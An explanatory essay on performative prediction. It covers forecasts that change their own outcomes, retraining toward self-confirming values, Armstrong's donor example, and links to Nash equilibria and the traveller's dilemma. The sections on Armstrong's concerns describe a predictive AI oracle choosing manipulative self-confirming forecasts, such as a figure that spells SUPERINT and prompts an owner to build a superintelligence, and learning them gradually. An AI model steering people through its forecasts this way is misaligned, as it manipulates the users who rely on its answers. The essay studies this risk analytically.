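# Why repeatedly refined forecasts can settle on a value set by their own influence

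## What happens when a forecast changes its own outcome?

Some forecasts can change the outcome they predict, because people who hear them can act on them. Economic forecasts can move prices, election forecasts can affect turnout, and a predicted travel time can change which road drivers take. Machine learning researchers call such forecasts performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something instead of describing something. For example, a person who says "I apologize" has apologized by saying it.

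### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

Frey (2017) points out in *Reactivity in Economic Science* that a storm does not change course in response to a forecast. But if somebody announces that a bank will soon have trouble paying its depositors, they may rush to withdraw their money, and the bank may then fail even if the announcement was unfounded.

The best-known account of the bank case is by the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a fictional Last National Bank, which in 1932 is solvent and can pay out much of its wealth quickly. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent. On a Wednesday morning anxious depositors queue at the counters, their queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton called a belief a self-fulfilling prophecy if it is false at the start but leads people to act in a way that makes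 it true. He added that the prophet will afterwards cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along. Anyone who checked the rumour against the outcome would have to mark it as correct.

It is hard to tell afterwards whether a forecast of a bank's failure was self-fulfilling, since some banks fail because they were insolvent. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes a counterfactual test of whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. The depositors' belief caused the failure if the bank would have survived had they thought it sound, but not if it would have collapsed anyway.

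A forecast can also fail because it changes behaviour. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote, though the more common term now is a self-defeating prophecy. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a crowd leaving a concert. A navigation service predicts that a small country road will be fastest, many drivers take it, and it jams. Something similar happened in 2017 in Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, in *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, describe how navigation apps sent so many drivers off congested highways and through the town that residents could not get out of their driveways.

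Whether a forecast influences its own outcome depends on what it predicts. Forecasting a storm doesn't move it, but a forecast of the storm's damage can make itself wrong, as Frey observes, because people who hear it protect themselves. The strength of the influence also varies. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports a modest effect of advice on traffic, from an experiment in ten US cities in which Google Maps steered drivers away from selected congested stretches of road. The change altered the advice for under 2% of observed trips, and median speeds on those stretches rose by about 2%.

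### The response function

Three terms help describe the size and direction of a forecast's influence. The announced forecast, x, is the predicted value that reaches the people who can affect the outcome. The response function, g(x), gives the outcome, or the average outcome, when x is announced. The default outcome is what would happen if no forecast were announced.

Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance that a certain kind of bank will fail within the month, and suppose that

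g(x) = 10% + 0.6x.

The general form is g(x) = s + βx. The background signal, s, is the part that does not depend on the forecast, here 10%. The feedback slope, β, is how much the outcome changes when the announced forecast rises by one unit. Here it is 0.6, so each extra percentage point in the newspaper forecast adds 0.6 of a point to the real chance of failure. A higher forecast raises the outcome if β is positive, as in Merton's bank, lowers it if β is negative, as on the country road, and has no effect if β is zero, as with the storm.

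In this example, the default outcome is a 12% chance of failure. It need not equal s, because printing a zero chance may reassure a few nervous depositors, while printing nothing would not. If the newspaper learns the 12% figure and prints it, some readers withdraw their savings. The chance of failure becomes 10% + 0.6 × 12%, or 17.2%, so the 12% figure, which was accurate before publication, is now too low.

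A self-confirming forecast equals the outcome it brings about, so g(x) = x. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Solving x = s + βx gives x = s/(1 − β) whenever β is not 1, and for the bank this is 10%/0.4, or 25%. If the newspaper prints 25%, a quarter of such banks fail, and the forecast looks faultless even though it is more than double the default.

"Self-confirming" and "self-fulfilling" are easy to confuse. A forecast is self-confirming if the outcome matches it, and self-fulfilling if announcing it pushes the outcome toward it. A match can occur even when the forecast's influence is self-defeating. Suppose 90 − 0.5x percent of drivers take the coast road when the radio announces that x percent will. Higher announcements reduce the share who take it, yet an announcement of 60 is followed by exactly 60.

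All this can be read off the kind of graph that *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses to introduce the subject. The horizontal axis shows the announced forecast, the vertical axis shows the outcome that follows, and a diagonal line marks where the two are equal. A forecast is self-confirming wherever the curve of g(x) meets the diagonal. The bank's line starts at 10% on the left edge, ends at 70% on the right edge and crosses the diagonal at 25%. The line is above the diagonal to the left of the crossing, so outcomes there are higher than forecast, and below it to the right, where outcomes are lower. The storm's line is flat and crosses the diagonal at the default outcome.

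When a response function is curved, more than one forecast can be self-confirming. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, gives an example in which a newspaper's AI system announces a probability p of a bank run, and the chance of a run is then p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so all three forecasts are self-confirming. The newspaper would be right whether it announced 10% or 90% for the same bank, so readers can't use accuracy to tell which forecast is closer to what would have happened if nothing had been announced. Other response functions have no self-confirming forecast, and since Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 thesis, economists have argued about when a public forecast can come true.

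### Repeated updating

Forecasters rarely know the response function. They see what they announced and what followed, and they correct the one in the light of the other. Repeated updating is the rule that replaces the forecast each round with one fitted to the outcomes that earlier forecasts produced. In its simplest form, which uses only the latest round, it reads

next forecast = g(current forecast).

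Suppose the newspaper covers enough similar banks each month to measure the failure rate reliably. It first prints the default forecast of 12%, and 17.2% of the banks fail. The editors conclude that they were too optimistic and print 17.2% the next month, when 20.3% fail. The following forecasts are 20.3%, 22.2% and 23.3%, and the remaining distance to 25% shrinks by two fifths each time. Each correction is reasonable given the editors' evidence and moves the forecast further from 12%.

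When the forecaster is a statistical model, engineers call the same procedure retraining. They gather fresh data, fit the model again and use the new version. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalised this as choosing, in each round, the model with the lowest average error on the data that resulted from using the previous model. For a single number judged by squared error, the best choice is the average of the observed outcomes, so the general rule reduces to the one above.

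The calculation assumes that the response function stays the same from round to round. Perdomo and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, requiring that the same announcement have the same effect whenever it is made. But the assumption does not always hold. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) points out that drivers who notice that the recommended road keeps filling up may learn to ignore the recommendation. The response function then changes.

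### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues introduced two standards for judging a forecast that affects its outcome, and a forecast can meet one without meeting the other. A forecast is performatively stable if it best fits the data it produces, so that updating leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error after accounting for its effect on the outcome.

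In the bank example, a failure counts as 1 and a survival as 0, and a forecast's score is its squared distance from the result. The average score is the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance of failure, (x − g(x))², plus the unavoidable spread of a yes-or-no event, g(x)(1 − g(x)). This spread is largest when the chance of failure is 50% and zero when the result is certain.

| Announced forecast | Chance of failure that follows | Squared gap | Spread | Average squared error |
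|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 12% | 17.2% | 0.003 | 0.142 | 0.145 |
| 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |

The stable forecast is 25%. If editors announced it and then tested other numbers against that month's failures, every alternative would do worse, and a forecast of zero would have an error of 0.25. But if they had announced zero instead, fewer banks would have failed, the results would have been easier to predict, and the error would have been only 0.1. Zero is the optimal forecast, although it is inaccurate because one bank in ten would still fail.

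Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data collected there never contradict the forecast. They also note that one can check whether a forecast is stable by gathering data under current conditions and seeing whether another forecast fits them better, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing what would have followed from forecasts that nobody made.

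The gap between the stable and optimal forecasts can be smaller than in the bank example. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin that carries one of two marks. The mark shows which way the coin leans, and θ is the strength of the lean the forecaster predicts. The true lean is μ + εθ, where μ is the background lean and ε corresponds to the feedback slope. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecast is 0.25 and the optimal one is about 0.33. The optimal forecast overstates the lean because predicting a stronger lean makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, but this only reduces the squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. At the other extreme, Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a predictor can be stable because it matches the outcomes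 it produces, and still have the largest error of all the alternatives when each is judged on its own effects.

### Equilibrium and the claim about refinement

Game theory has a related kind of resting point, called a Nash equilibrium. A best response is the choice that gives a player the best result, given what the others choose. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the others', so nobody can gain by switching alone.

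*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes 50 commuters choosing between two identical roads, where travel time on each is 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of commuters using it. An even split is a Nash equilibrium, because everyone needs 60 minutes and anyone who switched alone would need 61.6. With 47 on one road and 3 on the other, a driver on the crowded road could cut the trip from 95.2 minutes to 26.4 by switching, so this split is not an equilibrium. AI agents built on a GPT model nevertheless stayed close to the 47-to-3 split for 100 rounds. Each day a message named the road that had been less crowded and warned that many drivers were expected to switch to it, and the warning kept nearly all the agents off that road. When groups of 20 people received the same messages, traffic stayed near an even split.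 A pattern can therefore persist without being an equilibrium if the players do not respond to what they could gain.

A performatively stable forecast resembles an equilibrium in that the forecaster sees no reason to change it, given the outcomes that follow from it. This does not explain what determines the forecast's value. In the bank example the value is s/(1 − β), which depends on both the background signal and the feedback slope. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher concerned with systems that only answer questions or make predictions, often called oracles, made a much stronger claim in 2019. He argued that as a forecaster refines a prediction that influences its own outcome, the feedback between prediction and outcome entirely determines where the prediction ends up, and the background facts of the world do not. His example was a donor who changes the size of a gift on hearing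 it predicted.

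## Why does refining such a forecast lead away from the original facts?

Armstrong's donor can give up to £2,000,000 to a cause and has already written a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the recipient to predict the size of the gift. The donor then discards the cheque and writes a new one for £(x − 1), where £x is the recipient's prediction.

Suppose a donor gives £1 less than whatever the recipient forecasts. A forecast of £1,000,000 brings £999,999, so it is wrong. Revising the forecast to £999,999 brings £999,998, and every forecast down to £1 is wrong in the same way. Only a forecast of zero is accurate, because the donor has nothing left to subtract and the recipient gets nothing.

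Armstrong also describes a more generous donor, who writes a cheque for £1 more than the forecast, up to the £2,000,000 limit. The only accurate forecast is then £2,000,000. The two donors start with the same cheque, and their responses to a forecast never differ by more than £2, yet the accurate forecasts are £2,000,000 apart. Widening the range would increase that gap. For example, if the perverse donor were also a regulator who could fine the recipient, the only accurate forecast would be the largest possible fine.

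### Why the original cheque drops out

The perverse donor's response function is g(x) = x − 1 for any forecast of £1 or more. The background signal s is −1 and the feedback slope β is 1, so the formula s/(1 − β), which gave 25% for the bank, would require dividing by zero. On the graph of forecasts and outcomes, the donor's line runs parallel to the diagonal and £1 below it, so the two can meet only at the edge of the range, where the donor can't give any less.

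With a slope of 1, the sign of s determines which edge the forecast settles on, and the size of s makes no difference. Armstrong points out that the donor could subtract £100 or a single penny and the only accurate forecast would still be zero. If the donor partly kept to the original plan, the slope would be below 1 and the cheque would have some influence on the result.

The response function doesn't include the £1,000,000, which is the default outcome that the donor rules out by asking for a forecast. Armstrong notes that the cheque could have been for any amount without changing the accurate forecast. So a person who later learns that the recipient correctly predicted zero can't tell whether the donor had first meant to give £50 or £1,500,000. In a companion post, *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), Armstrong adds that without a very good understanding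 of how the world works, people have no idea where a self-confirming forecast might lie.

### Refining the forecast round by round

A recipient who knew the donor's rule could work out the answer at once, but Armstrong's claim about refinement concerns a recipient who meets such donors regularly and learns from the results. He compared the outcome to a game in *Nash equilibriums can be arbitrarily bad*, in which each player gains by naming slightly less than the other. He did not calculate how long the refinement would take, so the step counts below are derived from the donor's rule by arithmetic.

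Suppose every donor starts with a cheque for £1,000,000, the recipient's first forecast is £1,000,000, and each later forecast equals the latest gift. The forecast then falls by £1 a round and reaches zero after a million rounds, which would take more than 2,700 years at one donor a day.

The forecast does not become more accurate along the way. A forecast of £1,000,000 is £1 too high, and so is a forecast of £10. The error stays at £1 for a million rounds, then drops to zero. As a share of the forecast, it grows from 0.0001% at the start to 10% when the forecast is £10. The recipient keeps going because the last forecast was always £1 too high, so lowering it looks like the obvious correction.

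A more cautious recipient might forecast the average of all past gifts instead of the latest one. Let x(t) be the forecast in round t, so that the gift in that round is x(t) − 1. After t rounds, the gifts add up to t times their average, which is t·x(t+1), since the average is the next forecast. They also add up to the earlier total, (t − 1)·x(t), plus the latest gift, x(t) − 1. Setting the two sums equal gives

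x(t+1) = x(t) − 1/t.

The forecast falls by £1 after the first round, another 50p after the second and another 33p after the third. The total fall after t rounds, in pounds, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, which grows only about as fast as the natural logarithm of t. After a million rounds the forecast has fallen by £14.39.

| Next forecast | Fall after 1,000 rounds | Rounds to reach the floor |
|---|---|---|
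| Latest gift | £1,000 | 1 million |
| Average of the last two gifts | about £667 | about 1.5 million |
| Average of all past gifts | £7.49 | a number with more than 434,000 digits |

How much past data a forecaster uses affects how quickly the forecasts settle, but not the value they settle on. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for statistical models. Retraining on a weighted mix of data from earlier rounds has the same stable points as retraining on the latest data alone. In the paper's experiments, older data sped up the approach to a stable point, whereas in the donor example it slows it.

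The averaging recipient is a partial exception to Armstrong's claim that feedback entirely determines where the forecast ends up. The forecast falls towards zero, but so slowly that after any realistic number of rounds it is still within a few pounds of its starting value, £1,000,000. If the recipient had first guessed £300,000, the forecast would still be about £299,986 after a million rounds, even though every donor had written a cheque for £1,000,000. Averaging keeps the forecast close to the first guess, which reflects the default only if the recipient already knew it.

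### Why a looser standard of accuracy does not help

Averaging the acceptable forecasts does not reliably recover the amount of the original cheque. Every forecast from zero to £2,000,000 misses by at most £1, so all of them pass if a forecast only has to come within £1 of the gift. Their average is £1,000,000, the same as the original cheque, but Armstrong calls this match a coincidence. If the cheque had been for £300,000, the acceptable forecasts would still average £1,000,000.

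The average also moves if the donor's rule changes slightly. Suppose the donor subtracts £1 from forecasts between £1,500,000 and £1,600,000 and £2 from all others. The only forecasts within £1 of the gift are then £0, £1 and those in that range, so the average acceptable forecast is about £1,550,000, although the donor's original intention is still £1,000,000.

Accepting a larger error can't restore the forecast's link to the default, because the recipient still compares the forecast with the gift that follows the announcement, not with the default.

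### How often such cases arise

Armstrong doubted that anyone would, like this donor, give about £1,000,000 without a forecast but almost any other sum on hearing it predicted. Donations usually come from longer deliberation, often by several people with a particular purpose, and nobody can give more than they have. He concluded that self-confirming forecasts need not be related to the default outcome but are probably not far from it in practice.

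Armstrong accepted that political forecasts can bring about their own outcomes, but he thought this happens mainly in contests so close that a small push can decide the result. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a study of prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as public forecasts, also finds that the effect depends on circumstances. A market price is more likely to bring about the result it predicts when people have no strong rival signal to coordinate on, such as polls or an expert consensus. A price that makes victory look certain can have the opposite effect, because the favourite's supporters may stay at home.

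He made an exception for questions such as which stock on an exchange is the most undervalued. People who hear the answer will buy the stock and raise its price. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) describes how, if a public forecast offered a profit beyond the normal reward for taking risk, traders would keep buying until the price had moved far enough to remove that profit. An oracle that named the most undervalued stock would therefore usually be wrong soon afterwards. To be right, it would have to name a stock that was still the most undervalued after its audience had finished buying, which may not be the one that was most undervalued before it answered.

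### Forecasts that change people's plans

Armstrong worried more about forecasts that suggest a new course of action, such as the stock forecast, than about the donor example. He imagined the owner of a company worth $1 million, with a yearly profit of $100,000, asking a capable AI system to predict next year's profit.

The system predicts zero profit. The owner concludes that the forecast reflects some serious problem and that further work is pointless. He or she closes the company, so the profit is zero, as predicted.

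Suppose the system answers $10 million instead, ten times what the company is worth. The owner looks for a project in the company that could earn that much and finds a very risky one with a very large possible reward. The owner cancels every other project and puts all the money into this one, and with the extra funding it succeeds.

This can happen without habits as strange as the donor's, because each of the owner's reactions is a fairly sensible response to a forecast from a trusted source. The ordinary profit of $100,000 is what the company would make if it carried on as before, which it doesn't do if the owner closes it or gambles. Armstrong argued that people expect outcomes with and without a forecast to be similar because they assume the forecast will not change behaviour much, but here it changes behaviour completely.

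The forecast of zero is the more convincing example, because an owner can make it come true by closing the company. The forecast of $10 million comes true only if the gamble also pays off, and it is self-confirming on average only if the gamble's average return is that large. Most companies probably have no such gamble available.

Auditors make a pessimistic forecast when they warn publicly that a company may go bankrupt. *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?* (2021) notes a widespread suspicion that some of these companies would have survived without the warning. As with bank runs, the suspicion is hard to prove. Warnings and bankruptcies might be strongly associated only because auditors see information that outsiders do not and are good at spotting companies that are about to fail.

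Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives a numerical example similar to Armstrong's company example. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the startup receives. In Heitzig's response function, forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% are all self-confirming, while the chance of success with no forecast is 40%.

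If the oracle started at 40% and updated repeatedly, it would next announce about 31%, 23% and 17%, and approach 10%. Between 10% and 80%, each announcement discourages people enough to make the real chance lower than the forecast. For a startup with a default chance of 85%, the forecast would instead rise toward 90%. The default therefore matters more than it does with the donor, since it determines which self-confirming value the updates approach. But it does not affect the values themselves, and startups with default chances of 20% and 70% would both end up with a forecast of 10%.

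Armstrong also gave a deliberately extreme version of the profit forecast, in which the system predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The figure spells SUPERINT when its digits are split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and converted to letters of the alphabet. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, which then earns exactly the predicted sum. To make this prediction, the system would only need to calculate that announcing the figure makes it come true, even if it had no goal of creating a superintelligence.

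Armstrong argued that a purely predictive system would give such an answer only if the strange forecast would come true more reliably than ordinary ones and the system could find it. He thought the first condition was very hard to judge and that many systems would fail the second. For example, a system that had always made ordinary stock forecasts would be unlikely to suddenly find a highly manipulative one. But he feared that a system could reach one gradually, since even ordinary forecasts change behaviour a little and the system could learn which of them tend to come true.

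### Objections from readers

One reader of Armstrong's post asked why the recipient should not name the largest possible sum. With the perverse donor, a forecast of £2,000,000 brings in £1,999,999, almost twice the original cheque, and is off by only £1, the same as nearly every other forecast. The reader wondered what made the number a prediction rather than a statement of what the recipient would like.

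Armstrong agreed that the choice is obvious for someone who wants money. The story is meant to show how far a forecaster that aims for accuracy can move the outcome, in either direction. Still, that accuracy can cost the person relying on the forecast a lot of money. Switching from a forecast of £2,000,000 to a forecast of zero would remove an error of £1, but the recipient would give up £1,999,999.

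The same reader objected that a naive forecaster, one that only extends patterns in past data, is bound to fail against a donor who sets out to defeat it. Naivety does explain the million rounds of error, but the recipient would still lose the gift if the forecaster had a better model of the donor. A forecaster that understands the rule perfectly and still aims for accuracy will announce zero in the first round, which avoids the errors but leaves the recipient with nothing from the start.

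The reader also argued that a naive forecaster could never discover manipulative forecasts, because its past data contain no examples of them. Armstrong replied that relying on this would be unsafe, since the system might learn gradually. It could do so only if its accuracy improved along the way. In the donor's case, a system that tried small changes to its forecast and kept only those that reduced its error would never leave £1,000,000, because the neighbouring forecasts also miss by £1. It could move gradually towards predicting zero profit only if slightly gloomier forecasts already came true slightly more often, for example because nervous owners cut their investment.

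## What does a bad Nash equilibrium have in common with this?

Armstrong compared the recipient's falling forecasts with a game he called Almost Free Lunches. Two players each secretly write down a sum in pounds and pence, from £0 to £1,000,000. Both receive the lower sum, and the player who named the higher one pays the other £0.02. If the sums are equal, neither pays.

If both players name £1,000,000, each receives £1,000,000. But either could have gained an extra penny by naming £999,999.99, which would have paid that sum plus two pence, so this is not a Nash equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both players name £0 and receive nothing.

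### Why zero is the only equilibrium

If each player settles on a single sum, zero for both is the only pair that gives neither a reason to switch. When the sums differ, the player who named more receives the lower sum minus £0.02 and would do better by matching it. When they are equal and above zero, either player can gain by naming a penny less, which lowers the shared payment by £0.01 but earns £0.02 from the other player. When both are zero, a player who switches to a higher sum has to pay the other £0.02.

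Players might also choose at random among several sums. Call them Ann and Ben, let a be the highest sum Ann ever names and b the highest Ben ever names, and assign the names so that a is at least as large as b. Suppose a is above zero. If b is zero, Ben always names zero, and Ann loses £0.02 whenever she names a, so she should name zero too. If b is above zero, Ann can name b − £0.01 whenever she would have named a. There are then three cases:

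- Ben names less than b − £0.01. Ann is the higher bidder either way and receives the same amount.
- Ben names exactly b − £0.01. Ann now ties with him instead of paying him, and gains £0.02.
- Ben names b. Ann undercuts him and receives b + £0.01, whereas naming a would have brought her b at most.

The switch never costs Ann anything, and it earns her money whenever Ben names b, which he sometimes does. So naming a was not a best response, and a cannot be above zero in an equilibrium. Since b is no larger than a, both players always name zero.

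### Falling a penny at a time

Suppose the two play repeatedly, both starting at £1,000,000, and each names the best response to the other's last sum. The best response to any sum above zero is a penny less, so they name £999,999.99 in the second round, £999,999.98 in the third, and so on.

| | Almost Free Lunches | Armstrong's perverse donor |
|---|---|---|
| Next value | Other player's last sum − £0.01 | Last forecast − £1 |
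| Reason to change | A missed gain of £0.01 | An error of £1 |
| Rounds from £1,000,000 to zero | 100 million | 1 million |
| Value that no longer changes | £0 | £0 |

The missed gain stays at one penny at every step down, just as the recipient's error stays at £1. The size of the payment between the players hardly matters, and neither does the amount the donor subtracts. If the payment were £500 instead of £0.02, the only equilibrium would still be zero. But if it were a penny or less, undercutting would bring no gain, and any pair of equal sums would be an equilibrium.

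Players can also get to zero by reasoning alone. Nobody should name £1,000,000, because £999,999.99 never earns less and sometimes earns more. Once both players see this, £999,999.99 is the highest sum worth considering, and the same argument rules it out.

### What "arbitrarily bad" means

Armstrong also gave a version with only two options. It uses four amounts of money, n0, n1, n2 and n3, in rising order. Each player names n1 or n2, and a player's payoff depends on both choices:

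| | Other player names n2 | Other player names n1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player names n2 | n2 | n0 |
| Player names n1 | n3 | n1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard example of two people who each pursue their own interests and end up with a result that both dislike. Each player gets more by naming n1, whatever the other does, because n3 is more than n2 and n1 is more than n0. So both name n1, although they would each get more if both named n2.

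Any four amounts in this order produce the same equilibrium, so Armstrong could choose extreme ones: £0 for n0, £0.01 for n1, £1,000,000 for n2 and £1,000,000.01 for n3. In equilibrium each player receives one penny, a penny more than the worst possible payoff. If they had cooperated, each would have received £1,000,000, a penny less than the best.

"Arbitrarily bad" means that for any large shortfall and any tiny margin, there is a game of this kind whose only equilibrium falls short of cooperation by more than that shortfall and beats the worst payoff by less than that margin. This does not imply that equilibria are usually bad. Game theorists use a separate measure, the price of anarchy, for the loss in a given game.

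### The traveller's dilemma

Armstrong noted that Almost Free Lunches seems to be a variant of the traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu devised in 1994. Basu's Scientific American article *The Traveler's Dilemma* describes an airline that has damaged identical antiques belonging to two passengers, Lucy and Pete. The manager doesn't know what the antiques cost, so he asks each passenger to write down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. Both will receive the lower amount, with a $2 bonus for the person who wrote it and a $2 penalty for the other. If Lucy writes 46 and Pete writes 100, she gets $48 and he gets $44.

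The only equilibrium is for both to write 2. Basu designed the game to challenge how economists think about rational behaviour, because people who ignore the logic and write large numbers earn far more than people who follow it.

The equilibrium is low only because the travellers can lower their numbers in small steps. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (Ramírez, Smerlak and colleagues, 2023) examines the game when the travellers can choose between just two numbers. If the numbers differ by less than the bonus, as 99 and 100 do, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If they are far apart, like 2 and 100, both writing 100 is also an equilibrium, because a traveller who dropped to 2 would get $4 instead of $100.

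Small steps also matter in the donor example. A recipient who rounded every forecast to the nearest £1,000 would forecast £1,000,000, receive £999,999, and round that back up to £1,000,000 for the next forecast. But rounding would also keep the forecast at any other starting value, regardless of the amount on the original cheque.

### Forecasting as a game

The link between forecasts and equilibria becomes exact if we treat the audience's reaction as a move in a game. The forecaster chooses x to minimize the error. The other player represents the audience, whose best response to x is the outcome g(x). *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) states that performatively stable statistical models correspond to Nash equilibria, and performatively optimal ones to Stackelberg equilibria. The paper uses the link with Nash equilibria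 to show that stable models can be very hard to compute.

The forecaster's best response to an outcome is to predict it, so a Nash equilibrium of this game requires x = g(x), which makes the forecast self-confirming. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for a decision-maker who must satisfy constraints under conditions the decision itself creates.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side commits first, anticipating how the other will react. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a statistical model to decide who gets a loan. Applicants adapt to the model after the bank starts using it, so a bank that plans for this when it picks the model is a Stackelberg leader. The performatively optimal forecast is the leader's best choice. In the earlier example of a newspaper that forecasts bank failures, the Nash equilibrium was a forecast of 25%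 and the Stackelberg equilibrium was a forecast of zero. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the optimal forecast can never have a larger error than a stable one, because a leader can always commit to the stable forecast.

In Almost Free Lunches, commitment can make a large difference. If one player publicly commits to £1,000,000, the other's best response is £999,999.99, and the first still receives £999,999.97. The first player could also commit to choosing at random among several sums. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) works out the best commitment of this kind for the traveller's dilemma. That commitment gives both players the same payoff, close to the best they could achieve together.

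Commitment doesn't help the donor's recipient, because a leader who wants only accuracy would also forecast zero. The stable and optimal forecasts are therefore the same in Armstrong's story, whereas the Nash and Stackelberg outcomes in Almost Free Lunches differ by almost £1,000,000.

When several forecasters compete, a stable set of forecasts may not be a Nash equilibrium of the contest between them. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) simulates competing ride-share companies and finds one Nash equilibrium and one performatively stable equilibrium, and the companies' combined results differ between the two. In the Nash equilibrium, each company accounts for its own effect on the data, while in the stable one, each treats the data as fixed.

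### Where the comparison fails

The players of Almost Free Lunches want money, so zero is a bad result by their own standard. A forecaster that aims only for accuracy gains nothing from a larger sum, so only the recipient loses.

The moves also differ. Both players of Almost Free Lunches try to undercut each other, whereas the forecaster tries to match the gift and only the donor undercuts. With Armstrong's more generous donor, the same forecaster's prediction climbs to £2,000,000. Nothing in Almost Free Lunches pushes the bids up, because its rules always reward the lower bidder.

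Two players who both prefer a high sum can also look for ways to cooperate, and *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) discusses several. If they play repeatedly, each can punish the other for undercutting. They can take turns giving up some of their options, each checking that the other has done so. If the players are computer programs, they can read each other's code and cooperate only with programs that do the same. But a forecaster with a perfect score has no reason to bargain with the donor.

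Players who think alike may not need an agreement. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) analyses the traveller's dilemma when each player believes there is some chance that the other will copy their choice. With numbers from 2 to 100, writing 2 is an equilibrium only if that chance is 2% or less. At 3%, a player who writes 100 has an expected payoff of at least $3, which is more than the certain $2 from writing 2. If the chance is above two thirds, the only equilibrium is for both to write 100.

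### How people play the game

Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt published the best-known experiment on the traveller's dilemma in 1999. Holt describes the design in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*. Participants made claims between 80 and 200 cents over ten rounds, in sessions of about 10 to 12 people. The experimenters paired them at random each round, so they could learn how others tended to play without getting to know one partner. The bonus and penalty were always equal, and ranged from 5 to 80 cents depending on the treatment. The only equilibrium at each of these values is for both players to claim 80 cents.

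| Bonus and penalty | Average claim in the first round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 cents | About 180 cents | Rose slightly |
| 20 or 25 cents | Between 100 and 150 cents | Stayed in that range |
| 50 cents | Somewhat above 120 cents | Fell close to 80 cents |
| 80 cents | About 120 cents | Fell close to 80 cents |

With large penalties, people learned their way down to the equilibrium. With small ones, ten rounds of practice took them slightly further from it.

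Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, found an equally sharp contrast among people who played only once. Claims could run from 180 to 300 cents, and the penalty was either 180 cents or 5 cents. In both cases, the only equilibrium was for everyone to claim 180 cents. When the penalty was 180 cents, close to 80% of participants made the lowest claim, and the average claim was 201 cents. When it was 5 cents, about as many made the highest claim, and the average was 280 cents.

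Almost Free Lunches has a far smaller penalty than any of these, relative to the sums at stake. If people played it as they played the small-penalty treatments, they would name sums close to £1,000,000, as Armstrong said he would.

Training in game theory doesn't seem to change this much. Basu reports in Scientific American that 51 members of the Game Theory Society, nearly all professionals, played the original game, with choices from 2 to 100, for a real prize. Of the 45 who chose a single number, 3 chose 2 and 33 chose 95 or more. In a larger survey by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, with no money at stake, about 2,500 people chose a number from 180 to 300 with a penalty of 5. More than half chose 300, and fewer than one in seven chose 180.

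Playing the equilibrium can be expensive when nobody else does. Holt reports on a class in which ten teams of students played with a 10-cent penalty. One team's opponents claimed 195, 117, 117 and 100 in the first four rounds. Claiming 80 every time would have earned that team 360 cents, while claiming 200 every time would have earned 489 after paying the penalty in each round. Later the penalty rose to 50 cents, and claims in the same class fell to 80 after several rounds, so these students could find the equilibrium when undercutting paid well enough.

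*Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* varied each player's own bonus and penalty separately from the partner's. Changing only a player's own amounts had the same effect as changing both. A higher penalty for the partner also lowered claims, but only when the player's own penalty was low. This suggests that people respond mainly to what a high claim might cost them and less to how the penalty will affect their partner.

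### Noisy best responses

The proof that zero is the only equilibrium uses only whether one choice pays more than another. A gain of one cent counts as much as a gain of a dollar. Capra and colleagues analysed their data with a model in which the size of the gain matters. People usually pick better-paying claims, but they make mistakes, and cheap mistakes are more common than expensive ones. The probability of choosing claim i is

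P(i) = exp(πᵢ/μ) / Σⱼ exp(πⱼ/μ),

where πᵢ is the average payoff a person expects from claim i, and the sum in the denominator runs over all possible claims. The number μ measures the noise. If it is close to zero, people nearly always choose the best claim, and if it is very large, they choose almost at random.

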